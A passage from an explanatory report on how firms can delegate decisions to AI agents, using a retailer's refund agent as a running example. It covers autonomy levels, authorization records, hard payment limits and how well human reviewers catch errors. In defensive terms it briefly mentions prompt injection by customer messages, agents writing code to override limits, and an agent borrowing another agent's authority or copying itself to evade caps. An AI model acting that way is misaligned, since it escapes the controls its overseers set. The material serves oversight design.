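The sum also treats the clerk's error rate as fixed, although people may work less carefully when they no longer make the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this problem, in which a firm can do better by leaving a decision to an employee even if the AI finds the right answer more often.

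In the model, a firm has to choose a project without knowing which ones are good. The AI identifies the firm's best project with probability E. The employee learns about the projects with probability e, and raising e takes effort. The firm decides in advance who gets the final say, and the other party can still pass on what it has found. The employee's favorite project may differ from the firm's, and α is the share of the best project's value that the firm gets from it. The firm's expected return, as a share of the best project's value, is then:

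- if the employee decides: eα + (1 − e)E
- if the AI decides: E + (1 − E)eα

When the AI decides, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee has less reason to make an effort. The reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − E when the AI decides and to 1 − βE when the employee does, where E is the probability that the AI finds something and β is the share of the employee's own benefit that remains when the firm's favorite project goes ahead. Since β is never more than 1, the employee works at least as hard when making the decision.

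Suppose the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, α is 1, β is 0.5 and the cost of effort rises with its square. (These values are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) An employee with the final say would work hard enough to succeed 65 percent of the time, but one without it would succeed only 30 percent of the time. The firm gets a good project if either the employee or the AI finds one, so its chance of getting one is 89.5 percent when the employee decides and only 79 percent when the AI does.

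A better AI can leave the firm worse off. If the employee stays in charge, raising the AI's success rate from 20 to 50 percent would lower the employee's success rate from 90 to 75 percent and the firm's chance of a good project from 92 to 87.5 percent.

These results assume that the employee wants roughly what the firm wants. In the 70 percent example, the AI should decide once the employee's favorite project is worth less than about 81 percent of the best one. Writing for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) describes Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer applicants who look like themselves. The firm can let an unbiased AI overrule them, but they may then put less work into assessing applicants.

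The model includes no data on how much real employees reduce their effort. In the model, the AI can also tell whether it has found the best project, while a real AI agent can be confident and wrong. The argument is weak for routine refunds because extra effort by a clerk uncovers little. It applies better to disputed claims, where a clerk who is responsible for the decision might phone the courier and learn something that isn't in any database.

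### Levels of autonomy

A firm can also hand over part of a decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Runs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
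| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

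Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision and sketch how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same research request at each of the five levels. They consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes work that needs expertise and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, but say the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Exceptions might include work that people understand so poorly that intervening makes it worse, or a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

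They define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the retailer's customer service that is the customer, and the firm doesn't want customers approving their own refunds. The retailer should instead treat the employee responsible for the work as the user. Routine refunds could then run at level 4, with the agent paying straightforward claims and stopping when it gets stuck. Account changes could stay at level 1, where the agent finds the customer's records and the clerk does the rest. The same agent can work at both levels because the level is set for each kind of decision. The retailer would enter each level in the authorization record, which states what the agent may do and who is responsible (see "Setting out who may grant, use and withdraw authority").

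Feng and colleagues also propose a test for finding the highest level of autonomy an agent can manage. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, then with more help from a person each round until it reaches the required success rate. This shows the least help the agent needs, but the firm may have good reasons to choose a lower level of autonomy.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, criticize such scales because they offer only a few broad classes and leave room for subjective judgment. They developed a continuous score and tried it in a simulated supply chain. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies farther up the chain and harmed those nearer the customer. One simulation isn't enough for a retailer to choose a level of autonomy, but its results don't support the idea that more is always better.

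### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. It defines "fully autonomous" agents as those able to write and run new code beyond constraints that people have set in advance. This differs from level 5 on the previous scale, because an agent with three fixed tools could run with nobody involved, and an agent that writes its own code could wait for approval before running it.

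Their argument has four premises:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and people give up some control at each step.
2. Many of the risks to people increase as they give up control.
3. An agent that can write and run any code it likes may override the limits people have placed on it.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.

They conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, which leave people with some control.

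The first premise relies on a scale of how much control the model has over a program. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it chooses which steps to take and when to stop. The refund agent is at the fourth level, called a multi-step agent, because people decide which functions exist and the agent decides which to use, when and how. Above that level, a fully autonomous agent can create new functions.

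For the second premise, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports and examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that greater autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. An early inaccuracy can also lead to further mistakes as an agent takes more steps. For other values, such as efficiency, benefits and risks grow together. These findings make the premise plausible, but the review did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

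The argument draws the line at code because of its third premise. Developers who control which code an agent can reach can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but they cannot anticipate every program it might write for itself. The exact position of the line is unclear, though. The paper's table of levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, while its definition adds the condition "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes a small program inside a sealed test environment would be fully autonomous by the table but arguably not by the definition.

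The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Mitchell and colleagues note that some people believe fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error or help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control even over an AI with general, human-level abilities. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for independent checks on catastrophic decisions, but much weaker evidence for human control over decisions where errors are small and people make more of them than the machine.

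*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position and argues that it should hold indefinitely, because some of the reasons for it would still apply if AI became much better. One reason is that human oversight preserves work for people, and the paper favors keeping that oversight even where full automation would be profitable.

Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. If the retailer kept clerks on all routine refunds, it would spend an extra $43,000 a month and about 100 more customers would get the wrong result. This is a good argument against having a person make every decision, which Mitchell and colleagues do not ask for. The retailer could accept their conclusion and still delegate routine refunds, as long as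 the agent has a fixed set of tools and cannot run code it has written.

Their preferred alternative still depends on people being able to exercise the control they keep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. If they are right, a semi-autonomous agent may become less safe over time even if the agent itself doesn't change. The retailer would then have to include the cost of maintaining human oversight when deciding whether to delegate routine refunds. It doesn't face this trade-off with account changes yet, because its clerks are more accurate and, once the cost of errors is included, cheaper.

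## Setting out who may grant, use and withdraw authority

The retailer has decided that the agent will pay routine refunds, while clerks keep handling split deliveries, disputed claims and changes of payout account. Someone still has to authorize the agent to use the payment system. In many firms this happens when nobody objects at a project meeting and an engineer then switches the connection on. If the agent later pays the wrong people, everyone at the meeting can honestly say they thought someone else had approved the access.

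### Six decision rights

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with Capgemini, lists five decision rights that need a named holder for every agent. They are defining its role and scope, granting and expanding its authority, accepting the risk, supervising its consequential actions and approving material changes. The playbook covers withdrawing authority separately, under technical controls and the retirement of old agents. A firm should make withdrawal a sixth right, because the person who first notices a problem may hold none of the other five.

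| Right | Holder at the retailer | What happens if nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Head of customer service | The agent takes on any claim that reaches its inbox |
| Grant authority | Chief operating officer | The agent keeps whatever access the engineers gave it for testing |
| Accept the risk | Finance director | Nobody has agreed how many wrong payments are tolerable |
| Supervise | Shift supervisor | Alerts go to a shared mailbox |
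| Approve changes | Chief operating officer and finance director | A higher limit goes live as a routine software update |
| Withdraw authority | Any of these people or the on-call engineer, acting alone | The agent keeps paying while staff look for someone senior enough to stop it |

Different people need to hold some of these rights. Suppose the head of customer service could both grant authority and accept the risk. Her department would get the credit for the $43,000 a month that the agent saves, while losses from fraud would appear in the finance director's accounts. She could underestimate the risk even if she were honest. The World Economic Forum only partly separates granting authority from accepting risk. Its risk owner does both, but the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, must also sign. Each firm has to decide who settles a disagreement between the risk owner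 and the people running the agent.

It is also risky for the same person to supervise the agent and approve changes. In early January, returns double and the agent reaches its daily spending cap by lunchtime. A supervisor who could change the cap would probably raise it, because customers are waiting and she has no quicker way to clear the queue. The cap may well need raising, but she would be deciding under pressure, and nobody else would have a reason to lower it again in February.

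More people should be able to withdraw authority than to grant it, because stopping an agent too late could do far more harm than stopping it unnecessarily. An unnecessary stop overnight delays perhaps a hundred refunds until the morning. If the chief operating officer alone could stop the agent, it would keep running until she woke up, and stopping it would mean admitting that her own approval was a mistake. Whoever stops the agent shouldn't be able to restart it alone, though, because that would amount to granting authority.

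A firm with ten employees won't have six people to hold these powers separately. It can still require sign-off from someone other than the person who benefits most from the agent, and let whoever is on duty switch the agent off.

### The World Economic Forum's profile

The playbook's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, an authorization record for one agent system in one workflow. If the retailer also used its agent to order stock, it would need a second profile. The document has seven sections:

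| Section | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its boundaries and its owner |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with the checkpoints and approvers for serious ones |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of keeping the agent within section C |
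| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The results required for release and for any wider authority |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what the firm changes |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the agent, when the next review is due and what would bring it forward |

A firm fills in the profile over three phases. In the first phase, system design and assessment, it completes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests. The deployment owner and the risk owner then approve the draft. In the second phase, prepare and deploy, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a copy of the live environment where it can't do anything irreversible. Staff rehearse pausing the agent and revoking its access before the owners sign off on its release. The third phase, monitor and improve, lasts as long as the agent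 is in use. Each phase has a gate with set criteria, and a team that doesn't meet them goes back to the earlier steps.

Once the agent is live, an on-call operations owner supervises it and coordinates the response to incidents. Engineers maintain the controls, and people who know the work judge whether unusual behavior is acceptable. The firm must renew its approval if the scope, context, tools, authority or level of risk changes, or after incidents or a drift in behavior. The playbook requires renewed approval for changes that affect what the agent does in practice, so someone has to judge whether a new model version has that effect. The retailer would be safer renewing approval for every new version, because it doesn't know how a version will affect refunds before testing it.

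No outcome data support the profile yet. The playbook lists benefits that the framework is "intended to deliver", including faster deployment with lower risk, but gives no figures from firms that have used it. The playbook is based on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews with practitioners.

Duet, who leads data and AI innovation at the Forum's AI center, argues for the profile in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*. Duet's examples are two agents from the startup Andon Labs. One managed a café in Stockholm and ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its menu. The other ran a shop in San Francisco and struggled to match prices to demand. Duet calls both problems governance failures. A spending limit would have contained the first, but the second looks more like a lack of capability, and a record of permissions wouldn't have improved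 the agent's pricing.

### The delegation contract and Singapore's framework

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026, City University of Hong Kong Press) describes a shorter form, the "delegation contract", which is an internal record with no legal force. It states the purpose of the delegation, the agent's permissions and level of autonomy, the evidence the agent needs before it acts, when a case goes to a person, and what triggers renewed approval. A firm needs one if the AI's output can become an action of the organization without substantial human rework, but not if a manager is only asking a chatbot to polish a memo.

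Holmström separates permissions that firms often grant together. He has the firm decide separately whether an agent may read a record, draft a reply, send it, change the record, approve an exception or commit money. In his example, a billing agent may send a standard reply about an invoice only after matching the invoice to the ledger and finding the approved policy text, and it may never waive a fee. The evidence requirement is the most useful addition for the retailer, which could require an order number, a delivery record and the price paid before any refund. Holmström considers a capable agent without clear terms the most dangerous case, because its success encourages the firm to use it more widely.

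In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority suggests duties for each team: leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams set basic protections and users report problems. It also asks firms to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, build technical controls and help users act responsibly. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched the framework in Davos in January as guidance for organizations (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the current version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

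| | Authorization profile | Delegation contract | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One agent system in one workflow | One agent in one workflow | The firm's whole approach to agents |
| Who approves | Deployment owner and risk owner, plus others where the risk requires | Accountable manager and business owner, plus technical and risk reviewers if the agent acts alone | Each firm decides |
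| New model version | New approval if it affects what the agent does in practice | New approval | A review if it meets triggers the firm has set |
| Withdrawal | Tested ways to pause the agent and revoke access | Named people, a mechanism and conditions | Procedures for taking agents offline |

Dayos, a software firm in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, prepares another 30 percent for an engineer to approve and doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent. This is a sensible way to divide permissions, but the firm counts password resets as fully reversible. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, the firm can change it again but can't take back any data the impostor has copied.

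Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rate. The delegation contract is still a concept, with no outcome data. The three approaches agree on many points, but the Forum and IMDA cite each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A firm has good practical reasons to keep such a record, but nobody has yet shown how much harm it prevents.

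### A record for the refund agent

The retailer can fit its record on one page by borrowing from all three. The limits below are invented, like the agent's other figures.

| Entry | Terms | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, with the tested versions of its model, instructions and tools | The release system, which rejects other versions |
| Work | Routine refunds on single-delivery orders, at autonomy level 4 | The order database, which blocks orders with several deliveries |
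| Evidence | Latest test results, and the requirements for wider authority | The approvers, who check them before signing |
| Permitted | Read orders and delivery records; refund up to $200 to the card that paid | The payment system |
| Conditional | Refund more than $200, up to $1,000, once a clerk approves | The payment system, which waits for the approval |
| Forbidden | Refund more than $1,000 or more than the price of the goods; change a payout account; close an account | The payment and account systems |
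| Forbidden | Decide a disputed claim; promise compensation in a message | Written instructions, with partial automatic checks |
| Daily cap | $30,000 across all copies of the agent; further refunds wait for a clerk | The payment system |
| Owners | Scope: head of customer service. Grant: chief operating officer. Risk: finance director. Supervision: shift supervisor. Changes: chief operating officer and finance director | Their signatures |
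| Withdrawal | Any owner or the on-call engineer, acting alone | A switch that cancels the agent's access to payments |
| Dates | Starts 12 October 2026; expires 26 January 2027, or sooner if the model, instructions or tools change | Access that expires on the same date |

The third column shows which limits are firm and which depend on the agent's cooperation. The limit on disputed claims is the weakest, because the agent has to recognize a dispute before it can pass the claim to a clerk. Fixed rules can catch some of these cases, such as a second claim on the same order or a courier's record that contradicts the customer, but the agent has to recognize the rest.

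The cap assumes an average refund of $60. With 10,000 refunds a month, the agent pays out about $20,000 on a typical day, so a $30,000 cap leaves room for busier days. The cap limits how much a malfunctioning agent can pay out in a day, but it won't stop small, steady errors. If the agent overpaid every refund by $20, the retailer would lose about $6,700 a day while total payments stayed below the cap. The rule against refunding more than the price of the goods would block many of those payments.

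The profile and the delegation contract both schedule reviews, but an expiry date is stricter. An agent carries on under old terms if everyone forgets a review, whereas it stops when its authority expires, and the backlog of refunds soon alerts staff. The retailer has chosen an expiry date on a Tuesday after the Christmas returns, when clerks can take over if the renewal is late. An extension should depend on fresh results, and any wider authority has to pass a promotion gate (see "Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence").

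### Putting limits in the payment system

A model reads an instruction such as "never refund more than $200" as text alongside the customer's message. It usually follows the instruction, but nothing forces it to, and it may lose track of the rule in a long conversation. A customer may also write a message that the model mistakes for a new instruction from the firm, an attack known as prompt injection. If the limit is set in the payment system, the model can still request a $5,000 refund, but the system will reject it.

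For this reason, IMDA recommends fixed controls outside the model wherever possible, especially for risky actions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the firm should remove the agent's access to it. The World Economic Forum similarly wants a technical control for every limit on authority, and says that no critical limit should depend solely on another AI's checks.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this idea to its own payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that limits which employee records it may use, what expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total (base salaries plus a margin). Separate hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details.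 Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, so its account is partly an advertisement. A retailer can get much of the benefit from ordinary limits in its payment system, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to change them.

Fixed limits can't catch every risk. A payment program can reject an amount, but it can't detect whether an email promises a customer $300 for her ruined party. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where firms can't define the risk in rules. The retailer could use a model to hold back messages that seem to promise money, or have the agent choose from approved replies, which is safer but less pleasant for customers.

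Before release, an engineer should use a test account to try to break the limits, for example by requesting a refund of $201, a refund to a different card and a payment after the cap has been reached. She should also check what happens when no clerk is available to approve a larger refund. The request should wait, because if the system approved it automatically after a delay, nobody would review larger refunds at night.

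### Why an agent can't pass on authority it lacks

Suppose the retailer also has an accounts agent that is allowed to change payout accounts after an identity check. The refund agent is not allowed to change them, but it can send the accounts agent a message asking it to. If the accounts agent checks only its own permissions, the refund agent has in effect gained a power that the chief operating officer refused it, and a thief who can fool the refund agent can get payout accounts changed.

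The World Economic Forum closes this gap by limiting the second agent to actions that both agents may take:

authority for the request = first agent's authority ∩ second agent's authority

The refund agent has no authority to change accounts, so the accounts agent must refuse if the refund agent asks it to change one. Similarly, if the refund agent can pay up to $200 on its own and a finance agent can pay up to $5,000, the finance agent may pay at most $200 on the refund agent's behalf without further approval.

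The retailer's spending cap covers all copies of the refund agent. If the agent could copy itself and each of five copies had its own $30,000 cap, together they could spend $150,000. For the same reason, the Forum authorizes a group of cooperating agents as one system and asks firms to specify limits on the creation of new agents.

The rule also applies to people. IMDA advises that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a clerk who may approve refunds up to $100 shouldn't be able to set up an agent that approves refunds of $500. The rule is hard to enforce across several systems. IMDA notes that current identity systems are mostly designed for a single user with fixed permissions, and don't work well when an agent acts for several people or starts other agents. To enforce the rule, each request would have to carry a reliable record of who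 or what started it and what that person or agent was allowed to do.

### Formal and real authority

A record of permissions shows who has the right to decide, but not who in effect makes the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarizes their distinction, explaining that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A manager who signs whatever a well-informed subordinate puts in front of her has formal authority but little real authority.

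Park argues that an AI can acquire real authority when it proposes the options and describes the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign. At the retailer, clerks decide disputed claims. Suppose the agent summarizes each claim and offers the clerk two choices, a refusal or a $20 voucher. She picks the voucher, but she might have sent a replacement table leg if the agent had listed that option. If she opens the full file for only 10 claims in 100 and otherwise accepts the agent's recommendation, the agent effectively decides the other 90.

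Real authority can also shift through the design of the screen. Holmström describes agents that draft a reply in the same window where an employee can send it. Targets for speed then make acceptance the easiest course, and a recommendation becomes an action without anyone having granted the authority. (Reviewers who approve out of habit are a problem of their own, discussed in "Making human review catch errors".)

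Some of the agent's preferences among the options come from the firm's instructions, but others come from the supplier's training. To find out how far a firm can change them, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas and sampled each model's choice 50 times under each of four wordings. The first wording was neutral, and the others added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop to find the source.

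The results below cover the cases where a model initially favored the option that suppliers' training tends to encourage, such as stopping production:

| Model | Cases where pressure reversed the choice |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama, before training to follow instructions and values | 67% |
| The same Llama model after that training | 9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

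The training also changed whose interests Llama put first when it ranked the groups affected by a decision. The untrained version ranked shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers first 8 percent. The trained version ranked shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers first 42 percent.

The results suggest that a firm can't always change an agent's priorities by rewriting its instructions, though it may be glad that a model won't keep a contaminated plant running to please shareholders. All four models are small, and the prompts were deliberately simple, so current large models may behave differently. Park suggests that a firm can predict from a model's default answers whether pressure will change them. This worked fairly well for the trained Llama. But GPT-5 mini chose the same option every time under neutral wording and still reversed under pressure in a quarter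 of cases, so a firm would do better to directly test the change it wants.

No managers took part in these tests, so the results support the claim that suppliers influence which options an AI recommends, but not the claim that managers follow those recommendations. An agent's real authority will depend on how much the person signing knows. The retailer can keep more of that authority by having the head of customer service list the possible outcomes for a disputed claim, including a replacement or a call to the courier, and requiring the agent to show the whole list each time.

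### Central approval and agents that staff build

A firm also has to decide whether one central group approves every agent or each department approves its own. Jensen and Meckling's trade-off applies to this choice. The customer service department knows about split deliveries, which a central committee probably doesn't. But the department has its own targets, and it can't see that a dozen agents elsewhere in the firm use the same model and would share that model's faults.

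The main drawback of central approval is delay. If a committee takes six weeks to approve each new version and the supplier releases one every ten weeks, the retailer spends six of every ten weeks waiting for permission to use the latest model. Staff will be tempted to describe a large change as a small one to avoid the wait.

The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, varies its approval process with the agent's level of agency. IMDA reports that simple agents get a quick check, moderately independent ones need an impact assessment, and more independent ones may also need technical review and testing. MSD won't enable the highest levels until it has a system that enforces its policies while agents run. By default, it also confines agents that come with purchased software to that software. The case study doesn't report how long approvals take or whether incidents have fallen, but the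 principle is sound. A central team can set the maximum authority for each type of work and let departments grant anything below it.

It is harder to decide when agents that employees build themselves should go through the formal process. A clerk might use a simple tool to build an agent that sorts her inbox and drafts replies. Her colleagues might then copy it, and one of them might let it send the replies. The World Economic Forum would bring such an agent into the formal process once it interacts with company systems, operates across teams or takes consequential actions. Read strictly, this would cover an agent that only looks up order numbers, and requiring a long form for something so small would encourage people to hide it. Holmström's narrower test would apply once the agent starts sending replies that nobody has reviewed.

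The retailer could use the narrower test to decide when an agent needs full authorization, and ask for a two-line registration before that. IMDA recommends a central catalogue of agents and their permissions, which would also help the firm find agents that nobody uses any more. Registration relies on staff coming forward, so the firm should also control access. If the clerk's agent logs in as the clerk, it can issue any refund she can, and if it issues 400 overnight, the log will record them as approved by her. If the firm requires every agent to have its own identity and gives new ones no access to payments, she can experiment freely with drafts, but her agent can't send money until someone entitled to grant that authority does so.

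## Making human review catch errors

The retailer's authorization record lets the agent refund more than $200 once a clerk approves. The approval protects the firm only if the clerk notices when a refund is wrong. The firm can't tell from the approval log whether clerks notice, because a careless approval leaves the same entry as a careful one.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Coding agents offer a good way to study approval, since many of them stop and ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor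 recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.)

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, the coding agent in the study, and published these results to explain why the product would stop asking for permission by default. The set-up may also have made people look more careless than they are at work, because none of their own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

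In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, though, users reject 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, as a plan can be perfectly safe and still not be what the user wanted. Even so, people seem to read plans in a way that they don't read prompts. Many have given up on prompts altogether: a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. (Experienced users also have their own habits of interrupting an agent, which "Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence" covers.)

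Errors that look like good work are harder to find than a dangerous command, which is at least visible on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a firm can't find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

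Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of refunds, the retailer should give the approvals to clerks who have handled many claims, even if other staff are better with AI tools.

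### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error this bias causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A clerk might overlook a second claim on the same order because the agent didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The clerk might approve a $600 refund for a broken sofa even though the courier's photograph on the same screen shows it intact.

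The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Many approval screens add this extra work, because approving takes one click while rejecting means choosing a reason and filling in a form. The retailer could require the same two steps for both decisions.

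Telling people to be careful is less promising. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Accountability seems to work better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias.

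### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm, can override it and weigh all the relevant information. All three approaches assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but he finds that most of the evidence contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people recommended for release.

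In Green's account, officials who doubt an algorithm add a person to correct it. The person can't do so reliably, but the requirement makes everyone comfortable enough to use the algorithm. When it harms someone, the blame falls on the frontline worker who approved the decision, even though she had little power over the system. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only if people regularly overrule it.

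The retailer could easily make this mistake. Suppose someone proposes delegating split deliveries to the agent "with human review", even though it did poorly on them in tests. If nobody has measured how many of the agent's errors the reviewers catch, the retailer would be using a bad agent and making the clerks responsible for its errors.

Green's evidence is weaker for work that reviewers can check against a known answer, as when a clerk compares a refund with the order. Much of the evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no correct answer to compare with the machine's. Green also mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many errors by a tool that screens reports of child neglect.

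He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public approval. A retailer has no public to ask, but it can require the same evidence. The finance director, who accepts the risk, could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works.

### What European law requires

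Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand, monitor, intervene in and override the system. Firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

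The Act also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the firm using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets in an hour.

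These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that already have their own safety rules.

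An agent that pays routine refunds is probably not a high-risk system. But the National Law Review's examples of high-risk systems include credit assessment, so an agent that decides which customers may pay in installments might be one. The retailer should take legal advice before using an agent that way. For refunds, it can treat Article 14 as a reasonable description of what a reviewer needs, but it should not assume that a screen with an override button will catch errors.

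### Whether people and AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI system can make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

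Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that made predictions or classified things. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that agents use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

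AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts the result at a particular firm. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction. Comparing clerks who use an agent with clerks working alone can make the agent look successful even if the clerks are making some of its work worse, so the retailer should also test the agent alone.

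The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason to split a complaint so that the clerk judges only the damage, rather than have her recheck all of the agent's work.

### How much review a firm can afford

Review also takes time that people need for other work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

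By April 2026, the company had roughly reached its target, but review had not kept up:

| | Change from early 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer | 2.1 times as many |
| All pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1.5 times as many |
| Load per reviewer | Doubled |
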